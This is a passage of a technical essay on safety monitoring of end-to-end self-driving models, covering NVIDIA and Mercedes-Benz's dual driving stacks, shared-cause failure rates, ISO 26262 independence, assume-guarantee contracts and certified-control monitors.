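Better planners leave less for a checker to correct. On Fail2Drive, a benchmark of unusual situations in CARLA, AutoAgent0 raised UniAD's driving score by 23.0 points, SparseDriveV2's by 13.5 and BridgeDrive's by only 1.9. BridgeDrive had the highest score to begin with. It also supplied AutoAgent0's object detector, so when BridgeDrive was the planner, the planner and checker could miss the same objects, which may be another reason for the small gain.

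## NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz: a second, modular driving stack as the check

Argus checks plans with its own perception network and can hand the car to a simple rule-based driver. NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software, which Mercedes-Benz is introducing in its CLA, instead uses a complete second driving stack, meaning all the software that turns sensor data into driving commands. An end-to-end stack does the core driving with Alpamayo, the VLA model that writes a reason for each trajectory. A classical stack with separate perception and planning runs beside it for redundancy and safety limits. NVIDIA describes the classical stack as safety-certified.

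The classical stack produces its own object list, which restores the perception interface without changing Alpamayo, the driving model. Guan and colleagues expect practical end-to-end systems to need a runtime mechanism to constrain or monitor the planner, and note that developers can add one without giving up end-to-end learning.

### Level of automation and availability

Mercedes sells the system as MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO. It steers, brakes, changes lanes and turns at junctions along a navigation route, but the driver has to supervise it at all times, which makes it Level 2 on the industry's standard scale. A Level 4 car drives itself under defined conditions without supervision. The companies often call the system "Level 2++", but La Rocco points out in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* that no standard defines this term.

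In January 2026, NVIDIA expected the system on US roads within three months. By November, Mercedes-Benz's *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO* gave a launch date of the first half of 2027 for both the US and Germany. Bierenkoven reports in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* that selected owners in California were due to get early access in December 2026. La Rocco reports a similar programme for Stuttgart and Munich at the end of the year. Drivers in China already have a system with the same name, but Mercedes developed it with Momenta instead of NVIDIA, so its record is not evidence about NVIDIA's two stacks.

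Early test drives went fairly well. In San Francisco, the car handled a double-parked truck and oncoming traffic, but Bierenkoven had to take over in a construction zone. In central Berlin, La Rocco saw no need for the driver to intervene, although the car once turned right so briskly that a cyclist had to swerve around it. Nobody can tell from such a drive which stack chose the path or whether the classical stack rejected anything.

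### Two accounts of how the car decides

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a selector in his January keynote, a "policy and safety evaluator" that lets Alpamayo drive when confidence is high and otherwise returns to the classical stack (Rev, *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, 2026). Ralf Herrtwich, a senior director of automotive software at NVIDIA, described a filter to the trade publication DVN (2026), in which the classical stack receives the reasoning model's trajectories and checks whether each is safe to drive.

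The two accounts may describe parts of the same mechanism, but a selector and a filter fail in different ways. Suppose Alpamayo misses a pedestrian 40 m ahead and plans to continue at 15 m/s. A selector that relied on Alpamayo's confidence would probably leave it in control, since an apparently empty road is easy to drive on. A filter would reject the plan if the classical stack had detected the pedestrian. If Alpamayo has low confidence at an unusual junction but plans a safe path through it, the selector would switch stacks even though the filter would accept the plan.

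NVIDIA's other descriptions don't make clear which design the car uses. In S&P Global Mobility's *Q&A with NVIDIA*, Ali Kani, NVIDIA's head of automotive, described two diverse algorithms working together with classical guardrails. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* pairs Alpamayo with "independent safety checks" but gives no detail on their decision rules.

Herrtwich said NVIDIA assumes that the filter rejects perhaps 2% of the model's output, and he expects this to fall to 0.2% after a few more iterations. Waymo gives no rejection rate for its validation layer. Herrtwich's figure is an assumption, though, and he didn't specify what it counts. If it counts individual plans and the car makes ten a second, 2% means one rejection every five seconds on average, probably in clusters because successive plans overlap. If it counts driving situations, rejections are much rarer. In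 either case, the rate doesn't measure how many rejected plans were dangerous or how many dangerous plans the filter accepted.

### What the two stacks may share

The car's 27 sensors are ten cameras, five radars and twelve ultrasonic sensors, so it has no lidar. Mercedes-Benz says the computer that processes their data performs up to 254 trillion operations a second. NVIDIA gives the same figure for a single Orin chip, but Huang spoke of "dual Orins". The second chip may be a backup, or Mercedes may be quoting the figure for one chip. The companies don't say in these accounts whether both stacks run on the same chip. If they do, one hardware fault could stop both.

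They also don't say which sensors each stack uses. If the version of Alpamayo in the CLA relies on cameras, as the open version does, and the classical stack also uses radar, the radar could still detect a pedestrian whom Alpamayo missed because of low sun. If both stacks rely mainly on the cameras, the classical stack could miss the pedestrian too.

A classical stack can still contain neural networks. Herrtwich gave planning as an example of what works classically, but NVIDIA's safety report describes perception software that uses more than 20 neural networks alongside traditional signal processing. If NVIDIA trained those networks on the same recordings as Alpamayo, both stacks could have trouble with the same rare sights, such as a person lying in the road.

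Huang said that every line of code in the car is safety certified. The certificates in NVIDIA's safety report are more specific. For example, the inspection company TÜV SÜD certified the operating system to ASIL D, the strictest safety level for car electronics. TÜV Rheinland assessed DRIVE AV against United Nations requirements for complex electronic systems. These certificates are good evidence of careful engineering and fault handling, but they don't measure how often the perception software misses a pedestrian.

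### What the Euro NCAP award tested

Euro NCAP, Europe's independent car safety programme, gave the CLA the highest overall score of the 49 models it tested in 2025. Mercedes-Benz's *All-new electric CLA is the safest car tested in 2025* (2026) lists the four categories as adult occupant protection, child occupant protection, vulnerable road user protection, and safety assistants. The last two include automatic emergency braking, lane keeping and speed assistance. NVIDIA says that DRIVE AV contributed to the result, and that a car qualifies for the award only if it reaches five stars with standard equipment.

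The award is therefore evidence that the car's emergency functions work well when a person is driving. None of the four categories covers address-to-address driving, which Mercedes had not yet released in Europe, so the award can't show how well the classical stack catches Alpamayo's mistakes.

### Comparing plans with plans, or plans with objects

A monitor can compare the two stacks' trajectories, or test one stack's trajectory against the other's object list. Suppose the car is travelling at 5 m/s and a parked lorry blocks part of its lane 20 m ahead. The end-to-end stack plans to move 2 m to the left and pass without slowing. The modular stack plans to stop 5 m behind the lorry. Both plans are safe if nothing is coming the other way, but after six seconds their planned positions for the car are 15 m apart.

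A real error can produce a slightly smaller difference. In the second row of the table, a pedestrian stands where the lorry was, and the end-to-end stack fails to detect them.

| What is 20 m ahead | End-to-end plan | Modular plan | Distance between plans after 6 s | End-to-end plan against the modular stack's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked lorry, oncoming lane free | Passes on the left | Stops after 15 m | 15.1 m | No collision |
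| Pedestrian, missed by the end-to-end stack | Continues straight | Stops after 15 m | 15.0 m | Collision: alarm |
| Pedestrian, missed by both stacks | Continues straight | Continues straight | 0 m | No collision: the fault is missed |

No threshold on distance could separate the first two rows correctly. The object list can, because it shows whether anything is in the path. But testing a plan against objects requires a list from one of the stacks, whereas comparing trajectories requires no list and would work even with two perception-free models.

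A monitor can compare object lists from two driving stacks only if both stacks output one. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain et al., 2024) describes a monitor that compares lists from separate camera and lidar detectors on a model car, but only inside a zone calculated from the car's speed, steering and size. A two-stack monitor could use such a zone to ignore disagreements about objects the car can't reach.

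### A modular stack with an end-to-end observer

*Integrating End-to-End and Modular Driving Approaches for Online Corner Case Detection* (Kaljavesi, Su and Diermeyer, 2024) reversed NVIDIA's arrangement. On a research car at the Technical University of Munich, a modular stack based on the open-source software Autoware drove, while the end-to-end network TransFuser++ ran alongside it. Strong disagreement between the two was meant to reveal corner cases, rare situations that a driving system may handle badly. By design, the network could slow or stop the car but never steer it.

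The group chose the modular stack as the driver because its behaviour is easier to trace and certify. A network that only observes can also be larger and slower. The group suggests it could take about 1.2 seconds to respond, a typical human reaction time, although a car at 15 m/s travels 18 m in that time.

They measured sideways disagreement as

Lat = max |aᵢ − bᵢ| + mean |aᵢ − bᵢ|,

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the sideways positions of the two planned paths at point i. If the paths are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 m apart at three points, the result is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 m. The average reduces the influence of a single outlier.

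For speed, the network predicted one of four hazard classes, from 3 (no immediate danger) to 0 (brake immediately). The monitor raised an alarm when the class fell but the modular stack's target speed did not. This avoided comparing exact speeds, which the network predicted poorly, but even a slight drop in the modular stack's target speed was enough to prevent an alarm.

The tests took place on private ground with some traffic and a safety driver on board. When the car passed a parked vehicle, the modular stack correctly moved out while the network's path stayed in the middle of the lane. The network had learned in simulation from a rule-based driver that couldn't steer around obstacles. This disagreement, which is the lorry problem with the roles reversed, could have caused a false alarm. Comparing sideways positions revealed no genuine corner cases.

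Comparing speeds was more successful. In one run, a pedestrian stepped into the road from a partly hidden position and the modular stack failed to respond correctly. The network's hazard class fell, and the safety driver braked. Kaljavesi and colleagues conclude that the network could have averted a collision. They also saw false alarms and missed corner cases but counted neither, so the study shows that the idea can work without establishing how often it does.

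The two systems were also not fully independent. They used the same camera and lidars, and the network received lidar data that the modular stack had already processed. Some of the network's training labels came from the modular stack's object detector, so if the detector missed children in the recordings, those labels omitted them too. The speed labels offered some protection because the group set them partly by hand and partly from the car's acceleration under a human driver, who would have slowed for a child.

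ROSE-Drive and AutoAgent0, both from 2026, are closer to NVIDIA's arrangement because in both, an end-to-end model drives and a system with an object list checks it. However, their results don't show how often the planner and the checker miss the same hazard, which is the most important number for a second stack.

### How shared causes reduce the benefit

Suppose each stack misses one hazard in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both stacks miss the same hazard one time in a million, because 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001. Adding the second stack then reduces the number of hazards the system misses by a factor of 1,000.

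Now suppose that a share β of each stack's misses has a cause that affects both, such as glare on a shared camera. If p is the miss rate of each stack and the remaining misses are independent, then

joint miss rate = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 0.001 and β = 5%, the first term gives 50 joint misses in a million and the second gives 0.9, for a total of about 51.

| Misses with a shared cause | Joint misses per million hazards | Improvement over one stack |
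|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1,000 times |
| 0.1% | 2 | 500 times |
| 1% | 11 | 91 times |
| 5% | 51 | 20 times |
| 20% | 201 | 5 times |

The second stack is still very useful at 5%, but almost all the remaining risk comes from shared causes. Halving the independent misses of both stacks would lower the total only from 51 to 50, while halving the shared misses would lower it to about 26. A second radar, or training data from a different source, may therefore reduce the risk more than a better detector that uses the same cameras.

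If the two stacks share 5% of their misses, the correlation between their misses is only 0.05. That could easily arise between stacks with no code, sensors or data in common, because some hazards are hard for both to detect. Suppose 1% of hazards are hard, such as pedestrians in dark clothing on an unlit road, and each stack misses 9% of these and 0.01% of the rest. Each stack's overall miss rate is still about one in 1,000. Even if the stacks err independently within each group, they both miss about 81 hazards in a million, nearly all of them hard ones.

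Engineers can measure the dependence by checking what share of the hazards missed by one stack the other also missed. If each stack misses one hazard in 1,000, that share would be 0.1% if the misses were independent, and about 5.1% if 5% of them had a shared cause. Showing with 95% confidence that the share is below 5% would require the second stack to detect every one of 59 hazards that the first had missed. Collecting those 59 misses would take about 59,000 hazards. Showing that the share is below 0.1% would take about three million.

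NVIDIA could make this comparison from recorded drives, because both stacks run at the same time. Its descriptions of DRIVE AV don't include such a result, and the Munich study lacks the counts needed to calculate one. AutoAgent0 gained little with BridgeDrive, which used the same object detector, but this is only an indirect hint.

### The independence that ISO 26262 requires

ISO 26262 is the main standard for faults in car electronics. It grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D and lets engineers split a strict requirement between two redundant elements. For example, they can replace one ASIL D requirement with two ASIL B requirements, which are easier to meet. The elements must be sufficiently independent, so engineers have to show that no single cause, and no fault that spreads from one element to the other, can defeat both.

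Another permitted split leaves one element with the full ASIL D requirement and gives the other no safety rating. This would suit a large learned model beside a certified checker, since the safety argument would then depend on the checker. The two would still need to be independent, so that Alpamayo could not, for example, use up the memory or computing time that the checker needs. NVIDIA lists dependent failure analysis, the usual method for finding such dependencies, among its safety methods, and describes its approach as supporting "decomposable safety concepts". It doesn't explain in its safety report whether or how it splits any safety goal between the two stacks.

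Satisfying this condition doesn't establish the one-in-a-million figure. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken chip or a software fault. If both stacks work as designed but neither recognises a pedestrian in dark clothing, the hazard falls under a second standard, ISO 21448, which covers the limits of a correctly working system. NVIDIA's example for this standard is that perception must rarely fail to detect a pedestrian in the car's path.

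### Does the simpler stack hold back the better one?

If the classical stack makes the final decision, the car may drive only as well as that stack allows. DVN's interviewer raised a version of this objection with Herrtwich, noting that strong supporters of end-to-end driving see no further need for classical processing. Herrtwich replied that the filter rejects only about 2% of the model's output. His earlier description of the classical stack answers the objection more directly. He said it always drives correctly but not always comfortably, and can evaluate trajectories it would never generate itself. In the parked-lorry example, the classical stack would wait if it were driving, but it can still approve Alpamayo's plan to pass.

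This answer is convincing if the classical stack vetoes only plans that would cause a collision. It can then drive poorly and still be a good check, because finding a smooth path past a lorry is much harder than testing whether a given path hits anything. If it instead rejected every plan unlike its own, the car would drive much as it would with the classical stack alone, and Alpamayo would add little.

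However, the classical stack has to predict where other road users will go before it can detect a future collision. Suppose passing the lorry at 5 m/s takes six seconds, and an oncoming car is 125 m away and travelling at 14 m/s. If it keeps that speed, the two cars together cover 114 m, leaving 11 m to spare. If the classical stack assumes that the other driver might accelerate at 1 m/s², the total becomes 132 m and the stack predicts a collision. Alpamayo's plan may be based on good evidence that the other driver will slow down, such as flashed headlights, but a cautious filter would still reject it.

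Such mistaken rejections matter more as the end-to-end model improves, because they make up a larger share of all rejections. Suppose the classical stack now rejects 2% of Alpamayo's plans, including 0.1% by mistake. One rejection in 20 is then a mistake. If Alpamayo makes fewer dangerous plans and the total falls to 0.2%, with mistaken rejections still at 0.1%, half the rejections are mistakes. Engineers would then have good reason to improve the classical stack's perception and forecasts as well, even though it rarely drives.

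A late veto can also be dangerous. If the classical stack rejects the plan when the car is already beside the lorry, braking to a halt would leave the car in the oncoming lane. Like Argus, the system needs a replacement driver that can handle the situation at the moment of takeover, and a stack that would have waited behind the lorry may be poorly prepared to take over beside it. The filter should therefore check the whole pass before the car leaves its lane. Alpamayo 1.5 plans 6.4 seconds ahead, which is just enough for the six-second pass in this example but not for passing a longer lorry.

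## Whether assume-guarantee reasoning works without a perception interface

NVIDIA's classical stack produces its own object list, so engineers can divide the safety argument for that stack into perception and planning. A model that exposes no perception output has no such dividing line, so the usual argument fails. Engineers can instead try to draw the boundary at decoded perception heads, at the planned trajectory, at a certificate that accompanies the trajectory, or around the whole system.

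### The rule

An assume-guarantee proof treats a system as two parts, M₁ and M₂, that together must satisfy a safety property P. In a modular car, M₁ is the planner, controller and vehicle, and M₂ is the sensors and perception software. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, state the simplest rule:

if ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, then ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩.

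The first condition means that P holds whenever M₁ is part of a system that satisfies the assumption A. The second means that M₂ satisfies A without any assumptions. So M₁ and M₂ running together satisfy P.

*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) illustrates assume-guarantee reasoning with a car that must stop at red lights. The contract for the brakes and vehicle is that the car stops within three seconds whenever the perception network outputs "red". The network's contract is that it outputs "red" whenever the light is red. Together, the contracts imply that the car stops within three seconds of a red light, and separate teams can prove the two contracts.

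The second half is much harder to prove. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu propose proving it only for regions of similar images around known examples. They also propose a runtime guard that takes a fail-safe action when an image falls outside those regions.

A contract can allow some perception error. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines a perception contract as a map from each true state to the set of estimates allowed in that state. For a pedestrian 40 m ahead, the contract might allow any estimate from 39.5 to 40.5 m.

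### An assumption derived from the controller

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues applied the rule to an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates from a camera image how far the plane is from the line and which way it is pointing. A controller turns each estimate into a command to go straight, turn left or turn right. The plane must stay within 8 m of the line and within 35° of its direction.

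The group simplified the position to left of the line, near it (within 2.7 m) or right of it, and the heading to left, straight or right, so TaxiNet has nine possible estimates. They could not prove anything about TaxiNet for all possible images, so they worked backwards from the controller and the plane's motion, which together form M₁. Their algorithm lets the estimates take any value, finds the sequences of estimates that lead to a violation, and forbids only those. The remaining sequences define the weakest assumption, which is the least that any perception network must satisfy to keep this plane safe.

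This assumption tolerates many mistakes. Suppose the plane is right of the line and pointing right, so it has to turn left. Three of the nine estimates produce that command, and two of those are wrong. One places the plane near the line, and the other has it pointing straight. The remaining six estimates would take the plane off the taxiway or past 35°.

The second condition of the rule still requires TaxiNet to satisfy the assumption. The group could not prove this, so they turned the assumption into a runtime monitor that stops the system when an estimate violates it. A monitor on the plane doesn't have the true position, so they derived a version that uses only the sequence of estimates. This version has seven states, which match the seven combinations of position and heading that the plane can safely reach in the model.

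Suppose the plane starts on the line and TaxiNet wrongly places it on the left. The controller turns right, moving the plane to the right of the line. The monitor can track this move because its states encode how the controller and plane respond to each estimate. It now accepts only the three estimates that produce a left turn.

A model checker confirmed that the plane with this monitor stays within both limits. However, the probability that the monitor stops the system approaches 1 as the plane taxis longer, though more slowly with a more accurate network. In the data for one version of TaxiNet, when the plane was left of the line, the network placed it near the line 68% of the time.

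### The step that fails

If a single network that turns images into steering commands replaces both TaxiNet and the controller, M₁ models only the plane's motion, and the estimates that the assumption refers to no longer exist. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that when the interface carries too little information to keep the system safe, an assumption can become empty, meaning that no behaviour satisfies it.

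The taxiway monitor treats all estimates that produce the same command alike, so it would work equally well without perception output if it read the commands instead. This is possible because only the plane's own position matters, the monitor starts from a known position, and the model predicts each move exactly.

This changes when a pedestrian may be present, because going straight is safe on an empty taxiway and unsafe if someone is in the way, but the command is the same in both cases. A monitor that read only commands would have to forbid the plane to move. A monitor that read only planned trajectories would have the same limitation.

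Engineers can still write a suitable assumption, such as "if a pedestrian is in the car's path, the plan stops before reaching them". A simulator can test this assumption because it contains the pedestrian's true position. A car on the road can test it only if some component reports the pedestrian, and an end-to-end model with no perception output does not.

A modular system's object list makes it possible to state what a safety analysis assumes about perception, but analyses often leave this out. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, a 2025 review of safety guarantees for systems that combine software and physical machinery, finds that analyses of these systems rarely state their perception assumptions. Many seem to take accurate sensing for granted.

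### A boundary at decoded heads

The most direct fix is to add perception heads and write the contract about their output. Under that contract, the heads guarantee an accurate object list, as perception software does in a modular car.

The proof then needs a second guarantee, that the plan depends correctly on the list. In a modular car, the planner's contract provides this because the planner reads the list. With parallel heads, engineers would have to show that the planner produces a trajectory that stops in time for every possible set of internal features from which the head decodes a pedestrian in the car's path. As PARA-Drive's design illustrates, the planner may not use information that a head can decode.

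Proving this for a large planner is far beyond what Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu demonstrated. They report proofs for networks that advise drones on how to avoid other aircraft. Each network has five inputs and 300 hidden units, and the proofs cover 177 regions of the input space. In 52 of those regions, the proofs rule out only particular wrong answers. A driving planner that reads 64 tokens of 256 numbers each would have 16,384 inputs.

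Designers could instead give the planner only the decoded list. That would restore the old proof, but PARA-Drive's planner collided far more often when it received decoded boxes rather than internal features.

Engineers can avoid the proof by checking every plan against the decoded list while the car drives. But this moves the boundary to the trajectory, and the checker then relies on the heads for perception, so it misses what the planner misses.

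### Contracts on translations between representations

In the research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues propose contracts for the steps that turn one description of the scene into another. They argue that a guarantee about one component is useful only if the next component receives information with the same meaning, so they want engineers to verify that each step preserves objects, positions, timing and uncertainty.

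Suppose a head assigns a 60% probability to a pedestrian 40 m ahead, and the next program lists only objects above 70%. The planner receives a valid list that omits the pedestrian, so it can satisfy its own contract and still hit them. A contract on that program could require it to pass on uncertain objects with their probabilities, or to mark that part of the road as unknown.

Such contracts would also limit how much engineers have to re-verify. If a retrained perception network satisfies the same contract, the proof for the planner still applies.

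The proposal is less helpful for a perception-free model because it depends on restoring an explicit scene description. In the architecture that Zheng and colleagues recommend, large learned models help build this description but don't control the vehicle directly. They acknowledge that explicit descriptions can be wrong. If one omits a pedestrian, later reasoning can be formally correct about a scene that doesn't match the road. They expect testing to remain necessary wherever nobody can prove the link to the physical world.

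### A boundary at the planned trajectory

Engineers can also treat the driving model as a black box that may propose any trajectory. A checker approves or rejects each proposal, and a fallback brakes after a rejection. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes this structure as a doer, a checker and a fallback. Argus works this way, and so does Waymo's validation layer, as far as the company describes it.

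The assume-guarantee rule applies again if the system is divided differently. M₁ is now the checker's decision rule, the fallback and the vehicle, and M₂ is the checker's own perception. The driving model has no contract because the proof must hold whatever the model proposes.

The simplest such contract covers a stationary obstacle on a straight road. If the car travels at speed v, takes time t to begin braking and then brakes at rate b, it needs a distance of

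d = vt + v² / (2b).

At 15 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², the car travels 7.5 m during the delay and 18.75 m while braking, or 26.25 m in total. The checker must therefore detect every stationary obstacle in the car's path while it is at least 26.25 m away. The 0.5 s delay has to cover sensing, computing, the interval between checks and the time the brakes need to take hold. If the checker can misjudge distance by 0.5 m, it must detect the obstacle by 26.75 m.

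If a pedestrian is standing 40 m ahead and the driving model continues at 15 m/s, the car reaches that limit after 13.75 m, or about 0.9 seconds, and the fallback takes over 26.25 m from the pedestrian. If the model brakes gently at 3 m/s² from the start, the car stops 2.5 m short of the pedestrian and never triggers the fallback, because the required distance shrinks as the car slows.

The contract doesn't cover an obstacle that first becomes visible closer than that. If a child steps out 15 m ahead, the car travels 7.5 m before it begins to brake and reaches the child at 11.6 m/s.

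It also assumes a certain road grip:

| Speed | Braking rate | Clear road needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 6 m/s² | 26.25 m |
| 15 m/s | 3 m/s² | 45 m |
| 15 m/s | 1 m/s² | 120 m |
| 25 m/s | 6 m/s² | 64.6 m |

A checker that assumes dry asphalt on an icy road would approve plans that leave the car too little distance to stop. It needs either an estimate of grip or a cautious assumed value, which makes the car drive more slowly everywhere.

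Moving traffic requires stronger assumptions. Stopping from 15 m/s takes three seconds in total, during which a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s covers 4.5 m. If the contract allowed every pedestrian to step into the road at any moment, the car would have to slow to 1 m/s before passing someone who stands 1 m from its path. A usable contract has to assume that people on the pavement usually stay there, or that other road users meet certain obligations. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules, makes the second assumption. Its rules prevent collisions if everyone meets their obligations, but a pedestrian who doesn't can still be hit.

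The last assumption is that stopping is safe. Stopping may be unsafe on a railway crossing, in the oncoming lane or in front of a lorry following too closely. *AutoAgent0* brakes when none of its candidate trajectories passes the check, and this braking doesn't have to pass the check. A complete contract would need a separate argument that the fallback is safe in each kind of place where the car might use it.

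### Can the checker's perception be trusted?

The trajectory contract moves the hardest part of the proof into the checker. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond et al., 2021) explains why this is a serious problem. It starts from the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, carefully verified controller takes over from a more capable one before the system reaches an unrecoverable state. The Boeing 777, for example, pairs a complex flight controller with a simpler one based on the 747's control laws.

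Simplex works well when control is the difficult part. In a self-driving car, perception is more complex and error-prone than control, and Simplex doesn't provide a simple backup for it. Jackson and colleagues argue that a monitor with its own perception can't be verifiable, tolerant (intervening only when necessary) and sensitive (preventing accidents across a wide range of conditions) at once.

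They illustrate this with snow, which reflects lidar beams. A simple monitor might brake when 10% of the lidar points ahead are close, but it could miss a motorcycle, which can cover less than 10% of the view. Lowering the threshold would make the car brake for snowflakes. A program that distinguishes snow from motorcycles could solve this, but it might be too complex to verify.

The argument is persuasive for formal proof, but a checker can be useful without a proof. Argus reduced collisions substantially using an unverified camera network. A company can also measure how often its checker misses obstacles at 26.25 m and state the contract as a probability. Measuring that rate would require a large, representative set of obstacles, and if some of the same causes make both the checker and the planner fail, the checker would add less protection than its miss rate suggests.

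### A boundary at a certificate

Jackson and colleagues propose a monitor that does no perception of its own. The main driving software must supply a certificate containing the proposed action and sensor readings that show the action is safe. The monitor only checks this evidence, which is much easier than finding it. Each sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the driving software can select readings but can't invent them.

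The main example is a certificate for driving straight ahead. The software removes lidar points that it classifies as snow and passes on the rest, arranged in rows across the lane. The monitor checks that every point is beyond the stopping distance, that the points span the lane, and that no gap between them is too large.

Suppose the largest allowed gap is 25 cm and a pedestrian half a metre wide stands within the stopping distance. The lidar points from the pedestrian are too close, so the distance check fails if the software includes them. If the software mistakes them for snow and leaves them out, the density check fails because of the half-metre gap. The certificate can pass only if the lidar measured open space across the whole lane.

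The group proved by hand that the monitor's code carries out these checks correctly. They also proved that any obstacle wider and taller than the permitted gaps must contain at least one point, and used an automated prover to confirm the underlying lemma for rows of fewer than 100 points. The monitor has 32 lines of code, and the software that builds the certificate has 2,162. General-purpose libraries account for 2,064 of the 2,162 lines, so the ratio exaggerates the difference in how much code the group had to write. The difference in size would be much larger for a real driving system with neural networks.

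In tests on a one-tenth-scale model car, the monitor accepted certificates when confetti fell in front of the car as artificial snow, and rejected them when the software wrongly filtered out plastic cables that stood in for fallen branches. The test version omitted the signatures and used a fixed stopping distance.

The guarantee covers only obstacles too large to fit between neighboring lidar points. An earlier version of *Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, gives a setting that detects obstacles at least 90 cm wide at 96 m, the stopping distance from 70 mph. At that distance, it can rule out a car in the lane but not a motorcycle. The same angle between points corresponds to about 25 cm at 26.25 m. The lidar on the model car also had only 16 rows of beams, so it could miss a low horizontal obstacle, such as a parking barrier, that lay between two rows.

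*Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, by Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues, extends the idea to moving objects. The certificate groups lidar points into objects and gives each object a velocity. The monitor checks that the points in each object are close together and move consistently, that the points leave no holes in the view, that supposed ground points lie at ground level, and that no object is within the stopping distance for its speed. In a simulated scene based on the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, the monitor detected that a crossing bicycle was too close, which would have triggered emergency braking. The checks don't yet allow for sensor noise, and they can fail on surfaces the lidar scans at a shallow angle.

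### Certificates for end-to-end models

Jackson and colleagues assume that designers can justify the main controller with a logical safety case, and they say end-to-end learning challenges that assumption. A model that exposes no perception output produces a trajectory without selecting any sensor readings to support it.

A separate program could probably build the certificate for the driving model. It would collect lidar points along the planned trajectory and remove those caused by snow. This wouldn't require information about why the model chose the trajectory, and the monitor's check wouldn't depend on the program being correct. The advantage over decoded heads is that the evidence only has to show that the path is clear, so nobody has to prove that the plan depends on that evidence.

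The approach is much harder to apply to cars without lidar, such as Tesla's or the Mercedes CLA. A lidar return shows that the beam travelled freely up to that point, but a camera pixel doesn't directly show how far the space ahead is clear. Chow and colleagues also built a certificate for lane markings in camera images. It caught several errors by an open-source driving system but failed when paint was faded or other cars hid the lines.

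Certificates also provide little evidence about the future. Before the car passes a parked lorry, lidar can show that the oncoming lane is free, but the manoeuvre is safe only if the lane stays free for six seconds. The monitor would again need assumptions about how other vehicles move. A bug in the program that builds certificates could also make the car brake on an empty road, and Jackson and colleagues accept that this is a problem when braking is itself risky.

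### A boundary around the whole system

If no internal boundary works, engineers can write a contract for the whole car and test it in simulation. The contract then sets a required probability, for example that the car avoids a collision in at least 99.9% of scenes drawn from a stated distribution. The missing perception output adds no difficulty here, because the simulator supplies the true positions of everyone in the scene.

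If the car completes about 6,900 random scenes without a failure, we can say with 99.9% confidence that it fails in at most one scene in 1,000. Showing that it fails in at most one in a million takes about 6.9 million scenes, which companies with large simulators can run.

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) shows how much stronger the result can be when a system does have internal boundaries. The tool combines simulation tests, mathematical proofs and stated assumptions into one guarantee. In the main example, an emergency braking system must keep its distance from the car ahead. It takes the median of three distance estimates, from a radar, a laser sensor and a camera.

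The radar's manufacturer guarantees that the radar is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees that the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, two of the three values are accurate, so the median is accurate too. The group proved this case, which covers 35% of the scenes, and spent all their simulation time on the other 65%. After eight hours, they could guarantee that the system keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of scenes, compared with 91.55% when they tested the system as a whole. Both figures hold with 99.8% confidence.

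These are lower bounds, and the true success rate may be much higher. The tool adds up the parts' failure probabilities, so two contracts that each hold with 99% probability hold together with at least 98% probability. This bound is cautious, but it is valid even if the parts tend to fail together. The group also assumed that braking works as expected only 99% of the time, so the combined bound could not have exceeded 99%.

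A model that exposes no perception output loses most of this advantage. The median filter gives an accurate estimate if two sensors are accurate, but a network that merges sensor data internally can be wrong even when every sensor is right. Engineers could still use the tool to combine tests of the driving model with proofs about a separate checker.

The weakest point of a whole-system contract is the distribution of scenes. Suppose a car fails in 5% of scenes with a pedestrian in dark clothing at night and in 0.01% of all others. If these pedestrian scenes make up 0.1% of the test distribution, the overall failure rate is 0.015%. If they make up 2% of the scenes where the car operates, the rate there is 0.11%, about seven times as high. Vin and colleagues also note that their guarantee applies to the simulated system, and they leave the difference between simulation and reality to future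 work.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, account for changes in the environment by giving both the probability that the new environment fits the model used in the proof and the probability that the system is safe if it does. Moving from sunny streets to snowy ones would lower the probability of a fit instead of invalidating the safety probability without warning. However, their method relies on explicit state estimates, and they tested it only on two simple simulated tasks.

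Road tests avoid the simulator but take much longer. Jackson and colleagues cite a calculation that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo has now driven more than 200 million driverless miles, so such distances are feasible. But the calculation assumes that the system stays the same, and each software update makes past miles weaker evidence about the current car.

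### What remains of the safety argument

With a checker or a certificate, engineers can still make a conditional claim about collisions. At up to 15 m/s, the car will not drive into a stationary obstacle if the checker detects it at least 26.25 m away, braking starts within half a second, the road allows braking at 6 m/s², and stopping is safe. Engineers can test each condition, and the claim doesn't depend on how the driving model works.

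Without a perception interface, engineers can't trace a failure to a specific component. After a modular car hits a pedestrian, they can check the logs to see whether the person was on the object list. If not, the perception component broke its contract. Otherwise, the fault lies in planning or control. After a car with a checker but no perception interface hits someone, engineers can use the logs to find out why the checker approved the plan, but not whether the driving model failed to detect the person or detected them and continued anyway, so they know less about what to retrain.

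They also lose the ability to re-verify the driving model piece by piece, because retraining can change all of it at once. How much this matters depends on the boundary:

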